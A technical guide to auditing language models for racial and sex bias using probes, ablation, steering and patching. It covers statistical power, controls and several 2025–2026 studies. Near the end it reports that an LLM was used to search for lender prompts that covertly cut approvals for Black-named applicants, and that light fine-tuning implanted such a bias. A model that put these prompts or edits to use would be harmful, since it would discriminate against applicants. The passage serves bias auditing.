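Low selectivity doesn't show that an attribute is missing from a network's representation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompt-based probe that was 74% accurate on random labels, only 20 points below its accuracy on real ones. That small gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, though another test in the same study suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that random labels can't be learned from the representation. If a network represents "Lakisha" distinctly from every other name, a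 probe can easily learn any label for it, so accuracy on random labels depends partly on the network as well as the probe. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to run more tests.

Newer work designs the control around the shortcut the researcher suspects the probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning would lead to a right answer when copied into another run. Copying succeeded more often at earlier positions, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gave every position a random label, and another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, by an average AUC of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other. An auditor who suspects that a race probe is recognising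 templates can run the same controls with templates in place of positions.

### Shared templates and surface text

*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) measured how much a probe gains when the same templates appear in training and testing. Splitting the data at random raised the AUC by at most 0.011 over a split that kept each template entirely in training or entirely in testing. But the study used every template equally for both groups, so the template alone gave no clue to the label. Collected résumés lack this balance, and for them the gap between the two scores is a simple estimate of the leakage from shared templates.

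Another check is to train a classifier on the text alone. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) did this with sequences of three to five characters. It also randomly compressed the network's activations to 64 numbers, but according to the paper, this isn't a baseline for chance because the compressed version keeps some of the original information.

A probe can do worse than a classifier that sees only the model's text. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) tried to predict from a model's activations whether its written conclusion was correct. With labels from keyword matching, the probe's AUC was 0.856, while a classifier that saw only ten surface features of the answer, such as its length and format, reached 0.870. With better labels from two AI judges, the probe's AUC was 0.818 and the surface classifier's was 0.947. Keyword labels partly measure wording,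 so anything that tracks the wording will seem to predict correctness. Labelling applicants' race from a list of names carries the same risk.

*Structured but Silent* (2026) used probes to predict what kind of capability a user's request called for. On ordinary requests, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B was 94% accurate, compared with 83–86% for text-only classifiers. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probe was 60% accurate and the classifiers 36–39%. The probe captured something beyond the words those classifiers used, but its 34-point drop suggests that it also relied heavily on wording.

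If a probe predicts a protected attribute only as well as a text-only classifier does, the auditor has no evidence that the network represents anything more abstract than the words in the text. The network may still represent the attribute.

### Why probes pick up correlated features

A probe can also detect a different attribute that correlates with the one it was trained on. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports that probes for language learners' proficiency lost 37.9% of their performance on data from a different source, apparently because they had learned to detect languages and topics. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can use a correlated attribute even when the intended attribute's own features predict every label perfectly.

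Their theorem is about a probe that maximises the margin, which is the distance from its decision boundary to the nearest training example. Logistic regression without the λ penalty approaches the same solution on separable data if training runs long enough. The theorem assumes that:

- the activation divides cleanly into features of the concept and features of something else, such as profession;
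- the concept features alone can separate the two groups with a linear boundary through the origin;
- for the examples nearest to that boundary, the other features can separate the groups as well.

The probe will then always give some weight to the other features. Take an activation with one entry g for gender and one entry p for profession, and a training set of four texts:

| Text | g | p |
|---|---|---|
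| Woman, nurse | 1 | 1 |
| Woman, engineer | 3 | −1 |
| Man, engineer | −1 | −1 |
| Man, nurse | −3 | 1 |

A probe that uses only g and the probe (g + p)/√2 both classify all four texts correctly. The nearest texts are at a distance of 1 from the first probe's decision boundary, while every text is at a distance of 1.41 from the second's. Training for the largest margin will therefore produce the second probe, which weights profession as heavily as gender. Given a nurse's application with no sign of the applicant's sex (g = 0, p = 1), it returns a score of 0.71 and predicts "woman".

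Kumar and colleagues prove the general case the same way. They tilt the clean probe by a small angle θ towards the correlated feature, keeping its length fixed. The tilt multiplies the concept's contribution by cos θ, a loss roughly proportional to θ²/2. At the nearest examples, the correlated feature adds an amount proportional to sin θ, or roughly θ, so for a small enough angle the gain is larger than the loss. Examples further away may move closer to the boundary, but a small enough tilt keeps them outside the original margin. The clean probe therefore never has the largest margin.

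In the example, profession and gender are uncorrelated across the four texts, since each sex has one nurse and one engineer. They are correlated only in the two texts nearest the boundary. Adding a female engineer at (1, −1) and a male nurse at (−1, 1) would remove the advantage of tilting the boundary. Counterfactual pairs are useful for this reason, as long as every profession appears with both gender markers.

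Kumar and colleagues also tested probes on networks without the simplifying assumptions. They trained a model to detect contradictions using only sentences without negation words such as "never", so detecting negation could not help it during training. They then trained a probe for negation on the model's activations. When negation and contradiction were unrelated in the probe's data, its accuracy was about 50%, which correctly suggested that the model did not represent negation. As the two became more closely related, the probe's accuracy rose, even though the model had not changed. Similarly, if sex and profession match in 80% of an auditor's texts, a probe that detects only profession will be right about sex 80% of the time.

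Hai and Li found a related effect with a real gender signal. When they made gender labels in the training data strongly correlated with whether a sentence described a profession or a trait, the AUC on balanced test data fell from 0.699 to 0.615. Results at weaker correlations were noisy, so this is evidence that the correlation lowers AUC overall, but it doesn't establish precisely how AUC changes with the strength of the correlation.

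The practical check is to score the probe separately on the combinations that break the correlation, here female engineers and male nurses. Kumar and colleagues compare that accuracy with the accuracy of a clean probe, which they approximate by training on a single profession:

spuriousness = |1 − accuracy of the probe / accuracy of the clean probe|

If the probe is right for 60% of these applicants and the clean probe is right for 90%, the score is 1 − 60/90 = 0.33. A score near zero is a good sign. A probe that relies on profession can also ruin attempts to delete an attribute, because the engineer would delete some of the information about profession along with it.

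### How unmarked texts weaken a probe

Controls help to decide whether a high score is genuine. A low score needs a different check, because the test may have had little chance of detecting anything. For example, suppose an auditor knows job applicants' religions from a separate survey and uses a probe to try to predict them from the applications. Few applications mention religion, so most of the texts contain nothing for the probe to detect.

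Hai and Li call the share of texts that carry a marker the purity, written here as a. Their model has three clusters of activations. Marked texts from the two groups form two of them, with centres μ₁ and μ₀, and the neutral texts form a third halfway between. All three are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ. The separation s is the distance between the two marked groups, measured in standard deviations along the best direction:

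s² = (μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀)

In the earlier example with a mean difference of (2, 2) and variances of 1 and 9, s² = 4/1 + 4/9, so s is about 2.11.

To find the AUC, draw one text at random from each group. With probability a², both are marked. Their scores then differ by s on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of √2, so the probe ranks them correctly with probability Φ(s/√2). With probability 2a(1 − a), only one is marked, and the average difference is s/2. With probability (1 − a)², neither is marked and the probe can only guess. Adding the three cases gives the highest AUC that any probe can be expected to reach:

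AUC = a²Φ(s/√2) + 2a(1 − a)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − a)²/2

For s = 2.11, the AUC is 0.93 when every text is marked, as calculated earlier, but only 0.65 when 30% are.

When s is large, both Φ terms are close to 1 and the formula becomes

AUC = 1 − (1 − a)²/2

At 30% purity, 100 random pairs include, on average, 9 with two marked texts, 42 with one and 49 with none. A perfect probe ranks the first two groups correctly and half of the other 49 correctly by chance. That makes 9 + 42 + 24.5 = 75.5 correct pairs on average, an AUC of 0.755. Under these assumptions, a nonlinear probe has the same limit.

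### How well the formula fits real models

Hai and Li tested the formula on six models: four sizes of GPT-2, BERT-base and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each of four attributes (gender, race, religion and age), they wrote 340 counterfactual pairs, or 680 marked sentences, using contrasts such as "Christian" and "Muslim" or "young" and "elderly". Another 680 sentences used the same templates with "person" or "individual". They labelled these neutral sentences at random. The probes were logistic regressions on activations from the middle layer, averaged over tokens.

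With only marked sentences, the AUC was 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute. The estimated separations ranged from about 8 to 40, so probes with the same perfect score on counterfactual pairs can differ fivefold in separation. AI-written paraphrases of the templates roughly halved the separations, but the AUC stayed at 0.98 or higher.

With 300 sentences at 30% purity, the AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73, below the predicted maximum of 0.755. Hai and Li attribute the shortfall to the limited training data. Across nine purity levels, the prediction's average error was 0.015 for the median combination and 0.048 for the worst, which was gender in BERT.

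The fit is good, but it tests only part of the model. Every measured value of s was above about 6.6, where the curve is almost the same for any s, so most of the prediction comes from counting marked texts. When Hai and Li instead chose the value of s that best fitted each curve, it was between about 3 and 8 for 22 of the 24 combinations, usually far below the measured value. An auditor planning a study should probably assume that a real probe will perform as if s were about 4, even when the estimate from pairs is 20.

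Nonlinear probes generally did no better than linear ones. Across 72 comparisons, a kernel-based classifier had a median AUC 0.068 below the linear probe's, and a small neural network's was 0.015 below. The few improvements above 0.005 were mostly in BERT, where the linear probes had fallen furthest short of the formula.

### False alarms on pure noise

A score counts as a detection if it is higher than chance would normally produce. For a single test set with n₁ and n₀ texts in the two groups, the AUC of a probe that has learned nothing averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of

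σ₀ = √((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁n₀))

With 50 texts in each group, σ₀ is 0.058. A one-sided 5% test requires an AUC above 0.5 + 1.645 × 0.058, or about 0.595, so an AUC of 0.55 is not a detection.

Many researchers use cross-validation instead of a single test set. They divide the data into five parts, score each part with a probe trained on the other four, and pool the scores. Those probes share training data, so their errors are related. Hai and Li measured the effect by running their whole procedure on random noise, usually 1,000 times for each setting, and counting how often a nominal 5% test gave a false alarm.

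| Spread assumed for the test | False alarms on noise |
|---|---|
| σ₀/√5, treating five random re-splits as independent | 22–32% |
| σ₀ | 7–11% |
| 1.4σ₀ | 2–4% |

The true spread was 1.17 to 1.31 times σ₀, and the correction uses 1.4 to leave a margin. Even this correction failed, with 12% false alarms, when the sample of 1,000 texts came from a pool of 680 and so included duplicates.

Running many tests makes a false alarm more likely. On noise, a set of 24 tests using σ₀ produced at least one false alarm 83–95% of the time. Using 1.4σ₀ and a threshold of 5%/24 for each test reduced this to 3% or less in the settings that were run 1,000 times.

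### How many texts an audit needs

An auditor also wants a good chance of detecting an attribute that is there. For a 5% test to have an 80% chance of detecting it (80% power), the expected AUC must exceed 0.5 by at least (1.645 + 0.842)σ₀, or 2.487σ₀. With 100 texts this is 0.144, so the expected AUC must be at least 0.644. For large s, solving 1 − (1 − a)²/2 = 0.644 gives a = 0.156, so about 16% of the texts must be marked.

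The calculation also works in the other direction. At 5% purity and large s, the AUC exceeds 0.5 by only 0.04875. For equal groups, σ₀ is about 1/√(3n), where n is the total number of test texts, so

n = 2.487² / (3 × 0.04875²) ≈ 870

If the auditor uses cross-validation and multiplies the spread by 1.4, the requirement rises by a factor of 1.4² = 1.96, to about 1,700. The full formula gives these minimums for a single test set:

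| Purity | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 4 | Large s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10,900 | 3,100 | 1,200 | 870 |
| 10% | 2,700 | 790 | 320 | 230 |
| 30% | 310 | 95 | 42 | 32 |

Hai and Li also give a shortcut for the lowest detectable purity, 2.05 × 2.487 / (s√n) at this level and power. It assumes a small s and is badly wrong for the separations they measured. For s = 10 and 5% purity, it gives a sample size of only about 100 texts instead of 870. The error arises because the benefit of a larger s grows without limit in the formula, although no separation can help with texts that have no marker.

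The table assumes the best possible probe. In simulations with a known s, real probes needed 2 to 2.5 times the theoretical purity to reach 50% power. The required number of texts is roughly proportional to the inverse square of purity, so an auditor may need several times the number shown when the signal is weak.

### When the assumptions fail

The normal distribution matters mainly when s is small or moderate, because it determines how much the groups overlap. The cap for large s assumes only that the probe ranks marked texts correctly against everything else. If the clusters have different shapes or lie along a curve, a nonlinear probe might do better than the formula allows, though it showed no gain in Hai and Li's simulations of curved data with noise in every direction.

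The position of the neutral texts can matter more. If a model represents "person" the same way as "man", the neutral texts overlap the male cluster, and the probe can distinguish only marked texts about women. For large s, the best AUC is then (1 + a)/2, which at 30% purity is 0.65 instead of 0.755. At 5% purity, the audit needs about 3,300 texts instead of 870.

Hai and Li found that neutral texts lay between the two groups in 22 of the 24 combinations, though not always in the middle. In the other two, religion in GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large, they lay beyond one group's centre. Their formula for off-centre neutral texts gives a maximum AUC of about 0.60 and 0.57 at 30% purity, but the probes scored 0.72 in both cases. This is probably because a probe trained on the mixture can learn a different direction, along which the neutral texts do lie between the groups. The formula applies to only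 one direction, so it shouldn't be used as a general limit on AUC.

Neutral texts may also contain hints about gender. Hai and Li took 160 neutral sentences about occupations and labelled each one by whether men or women dominate the job. A gender probe trained only on marked sentences predicted these labels with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87. This did not affect their main results, because the neutral sentences had random labels there. But real applicants' sex correlates with their jobs. When Hai and Li made the labels match the occupational stereotype 75% of the time, the AUC levelled off at 0.64–0.69 as purity fell, instead of approaching 0.5. An auditor could take that AUC as evidence that the probe is sensitive to explicit gender markers when it mostly detects occupation.

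The evidence also covers only English sentences with explicit words for two groups at a time. Purity is harder to define for dialect, or for first names that only loosely suggest a group, because these don't divide texts neatly into marked and neutral.

### Present, absent or underpowered

Before running the probe, the auditor should count the marked texts, choose the smallest separation worth detecting, and calculate the number of test texts required. The threshold is 0.5 + 1.645σ₀ for a single test set and 0.5 + 1.645 × 1.4σ₀ for pooled cross-validation, or higher if there are many tests. The result should then be one of the following:

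- "Present" if the AUC is above the threshold on names and templates that were not in training, the same procedure with shuffled labels stays at chance, and the probe still works on combinations that break the main correlations. The auditor should say which markers the texts contained. If the score is high but one of these checks fails, the finding is that the probe detects something correlated with the attribute, and the attribute itself remains unresolved.
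- "Absent" if the AUC is below the threshold and the test set was large enough. This means that the probe found no linear signal of the chosen size, at that layer and for those markers. It is more convincing if the same kind of probe can detect a distinction that the model certainly represents, such as singular and plural, at the same purity.
- "Underpowered" if the AUC is below the threshold and the test set was too small. With 300 texts at 5% purity, this is the only honest report of a low score, since even a perfectly separated attribute would need 870. The auditor can collect more texts or add marked ones until they make up about 9% of the 300, which is enough for large s.

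## Testing whether the model uses the attribute

A probe that passes every check in the previous section shows only that race or sex can be decoded from the activations. Four tests can help show whether the model uses that information. Each test changes the activations and measures the effect on the decision.

### Why a decodable attribute may be idle

The layers after the probed one may not use all of the activation. Suppose they compute a hiring score from a two-entry activation as 3h₁ + 0h₂, and that h₂ is 1 for women and −1 for men. A probe on h₂ has an AUC of 1, but changing h₂ doesn't change the score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives this as one reason why accurate probes don't establish causal relevance. Such information is still useful to a language model, because the model is trained to predict all kinds of text. An applicant's sex helps to predict the next pronoun even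 if it has no effect on the hiring decision.

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found that a network that solves grid puzzles did not rely on the directions linear probes found in its internal states. The probes could read the task's variables, but deleting their directions had about the same effect as deleting random ones. Models can also differ in how much they use the decoded directions. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), two Llama models scored fairly well on both decoding and causal influence, while in Qwen3 14B the decoded directions often had only a weak effect on the model's predictions.

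### Ablating a direction

Ablation deletes the component of an activation h along a direction u of length one:

h′ = h − (u·h)u

In the earlier example, h = (2, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8), so u·h = 2.0. Removing the component along u gives h′ = h − 2.0u = (0.8, −0.6). The researcher runs the remaining layers from h′ and counts how many decisions flip. It also helps to record how far the model's score for "interview" over "reject" moves, since a decision can get much closer to the threshold without crossing it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) credits the basic version of this test to Elazar and colleagues, who in 2021 removed a probe's directions and measured the change in performance.

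A single random direction is a weak control. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, it accounts for 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length on average, so deleting it changes almost nothing. A fair control removes the same number of directions, and about the same amount of the activation, as the edit being tested.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer "True" or "False" deceptively about factual statements, and split its activations into sparse autoencoder features. They ranked the features by alignment with a truth probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features. Ablating features from both lists flipped 13% of answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Ablating an equal number of features from the probe's list alone flipped 6%, and ablating an equal number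 of random features flipped 1%. Every output was still a valid "True" or "False".

The random features hardly changed the model's predictions, probably because most were inactive on these statements, so the probe-only features are the more informative control. On held-out data, the gap between the probe-only features and the shared features was smaller, at 8.5% against 12.2%.

When ablation does change decisions, the cause may be something else that the direction carries, such as profession. It may also be the deletion itself. If the component averages 5 for men and 7 for women, setting it to zero creates an activation unlike that of any real applicant. A lack of change is no proof of idleness either, because the model may read the attribute from what remains outside the direction. (Ablation can also serve as a remedy, which is a separate matter from its use as a test.)

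### Steering along a direction

Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

h′ = h + αu

The researcher tries several strengths α in both directions and records the flips and the change in score at each. The usual control is a random direction of the same length. But pushes of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts, so Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions using pushes that changed the model's next-word predictions on 200 neutral sentences by the same amount.

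One of their experiments shows why this control matters. Steering Llama-3.1-8B towards "unknown" made it answer "I don't know" to many questions it had got wrong. Among questions where its wrong answers had been inconsistent, abstentions rose by 44 percentage points, but a random direction with the same side effect also raised them by 7. Almost any perturbation can change an uncertain answer, and the same may be true of a model's decisions about borderline job applicants.

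A null result needs a check that the method can change the model's outputs at all. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), the researchers first tried to steer a model towards a different answer at the position where it gives the answer. This worked for none of 400 items, so they declared the experiment uninterpretable under a rule they had set in advance.

A successful push shows that the later layers can respond to the direction, but not that they respond to the much smaller differences between real applicants. Researchers therefore need to report α in units of the natural gap between the groups.

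### The best direction to steer along

Many researchers steer along the direction their probe found. Sadeghi and Becker tested this choice with a family of directions that runs from the covariance-adjusted direction to the mean difference:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here I is the identity matrix, and increasing λ reduces the covariance's effect on the direction. A small λ gives a direction close to the adjusted one, and a very large λ gives the mean difference.

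They measured probing and steering along this family of directions in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, for truthfulness and sentiment. At the main layer of each model, the best probes had an AUC of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked better with directions closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, steering along a direction at or near the best probe had only 21–64% of the effect of steering along the mean difference.

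The same ordering appeared in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, and in 55 of those the best ranges for probing and steering did not overlap. The one combination without this ordering was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference did not steer the model.

The earlier two-entry example helps explain this. The cosine similarity between its adjusted direction, (9, 1), and its mean difference, (2, 2), is 10/(√82 × √2) = 0.78. A push of length one along the adjusted direction therefore moves an activation only 0.78 along the line between the groups. In the three models, the similarity was 0.25–0.46. The rest of the push goes into entries that help a probe cancel out noise but don't distinguish the groups.

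Sadeghi and Becker did not test race, sex or any other protected attribute. Their geometric explanation should apply wherever activations vary unevenly within groups, but the effect may be larger or smaller. It differed a lot even between the two concepts they tested, since the best sentiment probes steered about as well as the mean difference. An auditor should therefore steer with the mean difference between counterfactual pairs, even if the probe uses a different direction. If steering along the probe's weights has no effect, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the attribute.

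### Patching between the members of a pair

Patching replaces an activation with one from another run. The researcher runs the Lakisha Baker résumé and saves the activation at one layer and token. While the model processes the Emily Baker résumé, the researcher overwrites the corresponding activation with the saved one and lets the later layers continue. The result is often reported as a share of the full effect of changing the name:

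share = (patched score − Emily's score) / (Lakisha's score − Emily's score)

If Emily scores 1.2, Lakisha scores 0.8 and the patched run scores 0.9, the share is −0.3/−0.4 = 0.75. Repeating the patch at each layer and token shows which ones carry the difference between the names. The share is undefined if both résumés get the same score. Patching the last token at the last layer always gives 1, because the model computes the score directly from that activation.

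The natural control is a patch from a résumé with a different name associated with the same racial group. If patching from "Emily" to "Claire" has as large an effect as patching from "Emily" to "Lakisha", the test is detecting a change of name rather than race. Even if the effects clearly differ, the difference isolates race only if the names suggest the same age and social class.

Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, used a looser form of patching on OLMo-7B-Instruct. When they asked for a short description of a patient with multiple sclerosis, the model described a woman 94% of the time. They took the output of one layer's neuron block for the word "Male" in "The patient is Male" and patched it in at the last part of the disease's name. Patching in the output at its original strength did not make the patients male.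 At double strength or more, every patient became male, and the text stayed about as fluent as before, as measured with a separate language model.

Race was harder to change. It involved both early and middle layers, and patching several neighbouring layers at once worked better than patching one. Because the gender result required a doubled activation, it has the same weakness as steering. An unscaled patch between two members of a pair is closer to ordinary use, since the model really does produce that activation for one of the two applicants. (Researchers have also patched activations to study how models read an ambiguous "black" or "white", a case that comes up later.)

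### Searching for a causally aligned subspace

Patching a whole activation copies everything in it. Distributed alignment search looks for a smaller set of directions that affects the output in the way the attribute should. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, used it on hypothetical university and job applications. The procedure is:

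1. Take a target application and a source application with a different name and different qualifications.
2. Ask the unmodified model about the target's qualifications under the source's name, and record that decision as the correct answer.
3. Run the target application, but replace the part of its activation inside a candidate subspace with the corresponding part from the source.
4. Adjust the subspace by training until the decisions match the correct answers as often as possible.

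If P is the matrix that keeps only the part of a vector inside the subspace, the replacement in step 3 is

h′ = h(target) − P h(target) + P h(source)

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of new test pairs for which the decision matches the correct answer. Suitable controls are swapping a random subspace with the same number of dimensions and swapping the whole activation. Swapping the whole activation also brings in the source's qualifications, so swapping a subspace that carries race should score higher.

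This method can find a direction that changes the output through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this problem an interpretability illusion. Suppose an activation's first entry is 1 for women and −1 for men, but later layers ignore it. The second entry is always 0, but later layers would respond if it changed. The method might find the direction (1, 1)/√2. Patching a woman's value along this direction into a man's activation turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1). The output changes because of the second entry, even though that entry is normally the same for men and women. The edit is smaller than the natural difference between the two activations, so checking its size would not reveal the problem.

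Patching the whole activation does reveal it here, because the man's activation becomes (1, 0) and the output stays the same. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites such a case from Makelov and colleagues. Patching a direction in one neuron block reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 46.7%, compared with −8% for patching the whole block.

A subspace effect larger than the whole-activation effect is therefore a warning, but not proof of an illusion, because the direction that Makelov and colleagues validated also had a larger effect than patching the whole activation. *Whose Effect Is It?* also notes a reply by Wu and colleagues that effects through dormant routes can still be meaningful. For an auditor asking whether a model uses race now, the whole-activation comparison matters more. The source in that comparison should differ from the target only in the name.

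### Race subspaces and prompt templates

Nguyen and Tan gave Gemma 2B Instruct and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct applicant profiles with names suggesting one of four racial groups. In the admissions task, the profile also gave a grade average and the numbers of student clubs and strong recommendation letters. For Gemma, the best race subspace reached 85% accuracy in admissions and 84% in hiring, both at the last token. Accuracy at many other positions was no better than chance. The best result for Llama was 72%.

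In Gemma's admissions task, swapping the subspace outperformed swapping the whole activation at all 20 universities, and swapping the whole activation outperformed a random swap. This is good evidence that the subspace carries racial information that affects decisions. But the subspace has 500 of the activation's 2,048 dimensions, so it is hardly a single "race direction".

Nguyen and Tan measured bias as the standard deviation of the model's four decisions for the same qualifications (1 for yes, 0 for no), averaged over profiles and multiplied by 100. A score of 0 means that race never changed a decision, and the maximum is 50. They then replaced each applicant's component in the race subspace with the average over all races. In the original admissions task, this cut Gemma's score from 13.54 to 5.75 and raised the acceptance rate by 5 points. Deleting a random 500-dimensional subspace cut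 the score to 0, but only because the model then rejected everyone.

They next tried the admissions subspace in three new settings. The brackets show the change in acceptance rate in percentage points.

| New setting | Original bias score | Race component averaged | Random subspace deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring instead of admissions | 7.28 | 2.67 (+4.3) | 3.95 (+5.7) |
| Bulleted list instead of prose | 9.50 | 3.11 (−37.2) | 6.52 (+23.0) |
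| Race stated outright | 22.32 | 4.83 (+20.5) | 23.03 (−5.3) |

The subspace trained on prose did not transfer well to bulleted lists, even though they contained the same kind of information. Averaging the race component left almost nobody admitted, and in the swap test the subspace did no better than a random one. Transfer from lists to prose worked better, reducing bias from 10.94 to 6.44 with little change in acceptance. When the profile stated the applicant's race, averaging the entire activation worked about as well as averaging the race component.

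Deleting a random subspace achieved most of the bias reduction that Nguyen and Tan count as a successful transfer to hiring. The effects of random deletion also varied widely across settings, from rejecting everyone to accepting more people, so one random draw is not enough for a control. For Llama, none of the transfers meaningfully reduced bias. An auditor who finds that a model uses race through a particular subspace should therefore name the template used and repeat the test on every format the employer uses.

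### Equal approvals in a mortgage model

Tripathy and Buckmann of the Bank of England tested Gemma-3-12B-IT, the model they used for mortgage decisions, on 1,500 pairs of applications. The applications in each pair differed only in whether the name was associated with Black or White people, and the model had to approve or deny each one. It approved 27.13% of the applications with Black names and 27.27% of those with White names. The name changed the decision in 22 pairs, but not in a consistent racial direction, as 12 of the changes favoured the White name and 10 the Black one.

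The average difference between the model's activations for the two versions grew from a length near 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann interpret this as the model amplifying a racial signal and then suppressing it. But they also report that the difference was about 1% of the size of the activations at both layer 24 and layer 46, so most of the growth between those layers probably reflects a general increase in activation size.

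Tripathy and Buckmann ran the steering test on 100 pairs, in which the model had approved 32 applications with White names. Adding the average difference in the direction of Black names at layers 18 to 24 flipped almost all 32 to denials. When they steered applications the model had denied, few flipped to approvals, whether they steered from Black towards White or the reverse. They conclude that the hidden bias is asymmetric and that tests of outputs alone can't detect this.

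The near-complete flips needed a strength of 40, meaning 40 times the average effect of changing the name. That effect is about 1% of the activation's size at layer 24, so the push was about 40% as large as the activation. The asymmetry could also arise simply because denied applications were further from the threshold than approved ones, so the same push flipped fewer of them. Comparing the average change in score would help distinguish these explanations.

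In a placebo test, Tripathy and Buckmann steered with the average difference between names from the same racial group, which flipped far fewer decisions. This helps to rule out a general effect of changing names. However, the placebo vectors were also much shorter, so they changed the activations less at the same steering strength. In another test, vectors from late layers, added at layer 24, flipped more decisions than layer 24's own vector, but they were also longer. Rescaling the vectors to equal length would make both comparisons more convincing.

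Two other models also approved both groups at similar rates. In Qwen2.5-14B, steering was most effective on applications with Black names, the reverse of the asymmetry in Gemma. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering made the output incoherent before it reliably flipped decisions. The direction of the effect in Gemma therefore may not hold in other models.

### A model's estimate of a user's competence

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, tested whether a user's group affects how competent a model takes the user to be. They computed an expertise direction as the mean difference between activations for expert statements and for novice ones, such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic", and used an activation's component along this direction as the model's estimate of competence. They gave Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B 100 work questions in each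 of 20 professions, adding details such as "For reference, I'm a woman". The outcome was the reading level of the model's answer, based on features such as sentence length and uncommon words.

Expertise scores were higher for adults than for children, as they should be. They also varied by race, gender and income, and the pattern differed between models. Gemma-2-2B gave higher scores to White and Black users than to Hispanic and Asian users, while Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users. Reading levels hardly changed with race or gender. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that tests of behaviour can miss associations inside the model.

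Their evidence for race and gender is weaker than this suggests. The caption to their main chart reports no significant differences between those groups, and an appendix reports none in the hiring task, where Gemma-2-9B's average expertise scores for Black and White men and women all fell between 67.0 and 67.3. Income had a clearer effect, but it also changed the reading level of the answers, so a test of outputs would have detected the effect.

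They also steered the models while having them assess 111 résumés for an IT job. Gemma-2-2B hired 49.6% of candidates without steering, 74.6% when steered towards expertise and 24.8% when steered away from it. Llama-3-8B hired 95.3% without steering and 41.2% when steered away from expertise. Yet the candidates that Llama rejected without steering often had higher expertise scores than those it hired. Steering along the expertise direction could therefore change Llama's decisions, even though its decisions without steering did not follow that direction.

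### Effects that appear only under intervention

An effect that appears only when researchers add 40 times an average racial difference to a model's activations may never arise when a bank uses the model to assess a mortgage. A model that ignores a racial signal might also be doing what the law requires.

Fuentes and Mueller reply that hidden biases could in theory surface, because hostile prompts and fine-tuning have brought out other behaviours that developers had trained models to avoid. This is an argument by analogy, since they did not test it on their own models. Tripathy and Buckmann did. They had another language model search for instructions that would lower approvals for Black names without openly asking for discrimination. The best prompts from four searches gave these approval rates on 500 new pairs:

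| What the prompt emphasised | White names | Black names |
|---|---|---|
| "Social credibility", including the applicant's name | 37.6% | 10.0% |
| How well the name and location fit together | 24.4% | 2.8% |
| "Professional pedigree" | 15.6% | 7.8% |
| Whether the profile felt familiar | 19.6% | 17.8% |

The two largest gaps came from prompts that told the model to consider the name, which a lender should know not to do. The third prompt is more worrying because it never mentioned names and a lender could plausibly write something like it, yet the approval rate for Black names was half that for White names. These gaps are visible in the outputs, so an auditor can look for them by running the counterfactual-pair test with the exact instructions the lender will use and rerunning it whenever those instructions change.

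Tripathy and Buckmann also fine-tuned the model on 500 pairs, changing only 5,888 parameters in one layer, and produced a consistent bias against Black names. The training explicitly rewarded denials for those names, so the result shows how little training someone would need to add such a bias. It leaves open whether fine-tuning on ordinary mortgage data would do the same.

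## Checking whether the representation survives fine-tuning

An audit describes one version of a model. When the vendor fine-tunes the model, any of its activations can change, and a direction that separated men from women before may separate them poorly afterwards. The auditor can find out what has changed by scoring the same texts with two probes.

### The frozen probe and the refitted probe

The auditor needs the old probe, the texts that trained it, and a set of test texts that played no part in training. After the update, the steps are:

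1. Run both sets of texts through the new model and collect activations from the same layer and token as before.
2. Score the test texts with the old probe exactly as it was, including any averages it uses to rescale its inputs. This is the frozen probe.
3. Train a new probe on the new activations of the old training texts, with the same method and settings, and score the same test texts. This is the refitted probe.

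| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The attribute is still decodable in much the same place. |
| Fails | Works | The representation has moved. |
| Fails | Fails | The attribute is lost, or is no longer linear at this layer and token. |
| Works | Fails | The refitting went wrong, perhaps for lack of training texts. |

A probe "works" here if its AUC is above the detection threshold worked out earlier. In many cases, the representation has moved only part of the way. For example, if the frozen probe scores 0.80 and the refitted one 0.95, the gap shows how much signal the old probe now misses. To judge whether a gap is real, the auditor can randomly resample whole templates from the test set with replacement and recalculate both AUCs on each resample. Both probes are tested on the same mix of easy and hard texts, so much of the chance variation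 cancels in the difference between their AUCs.

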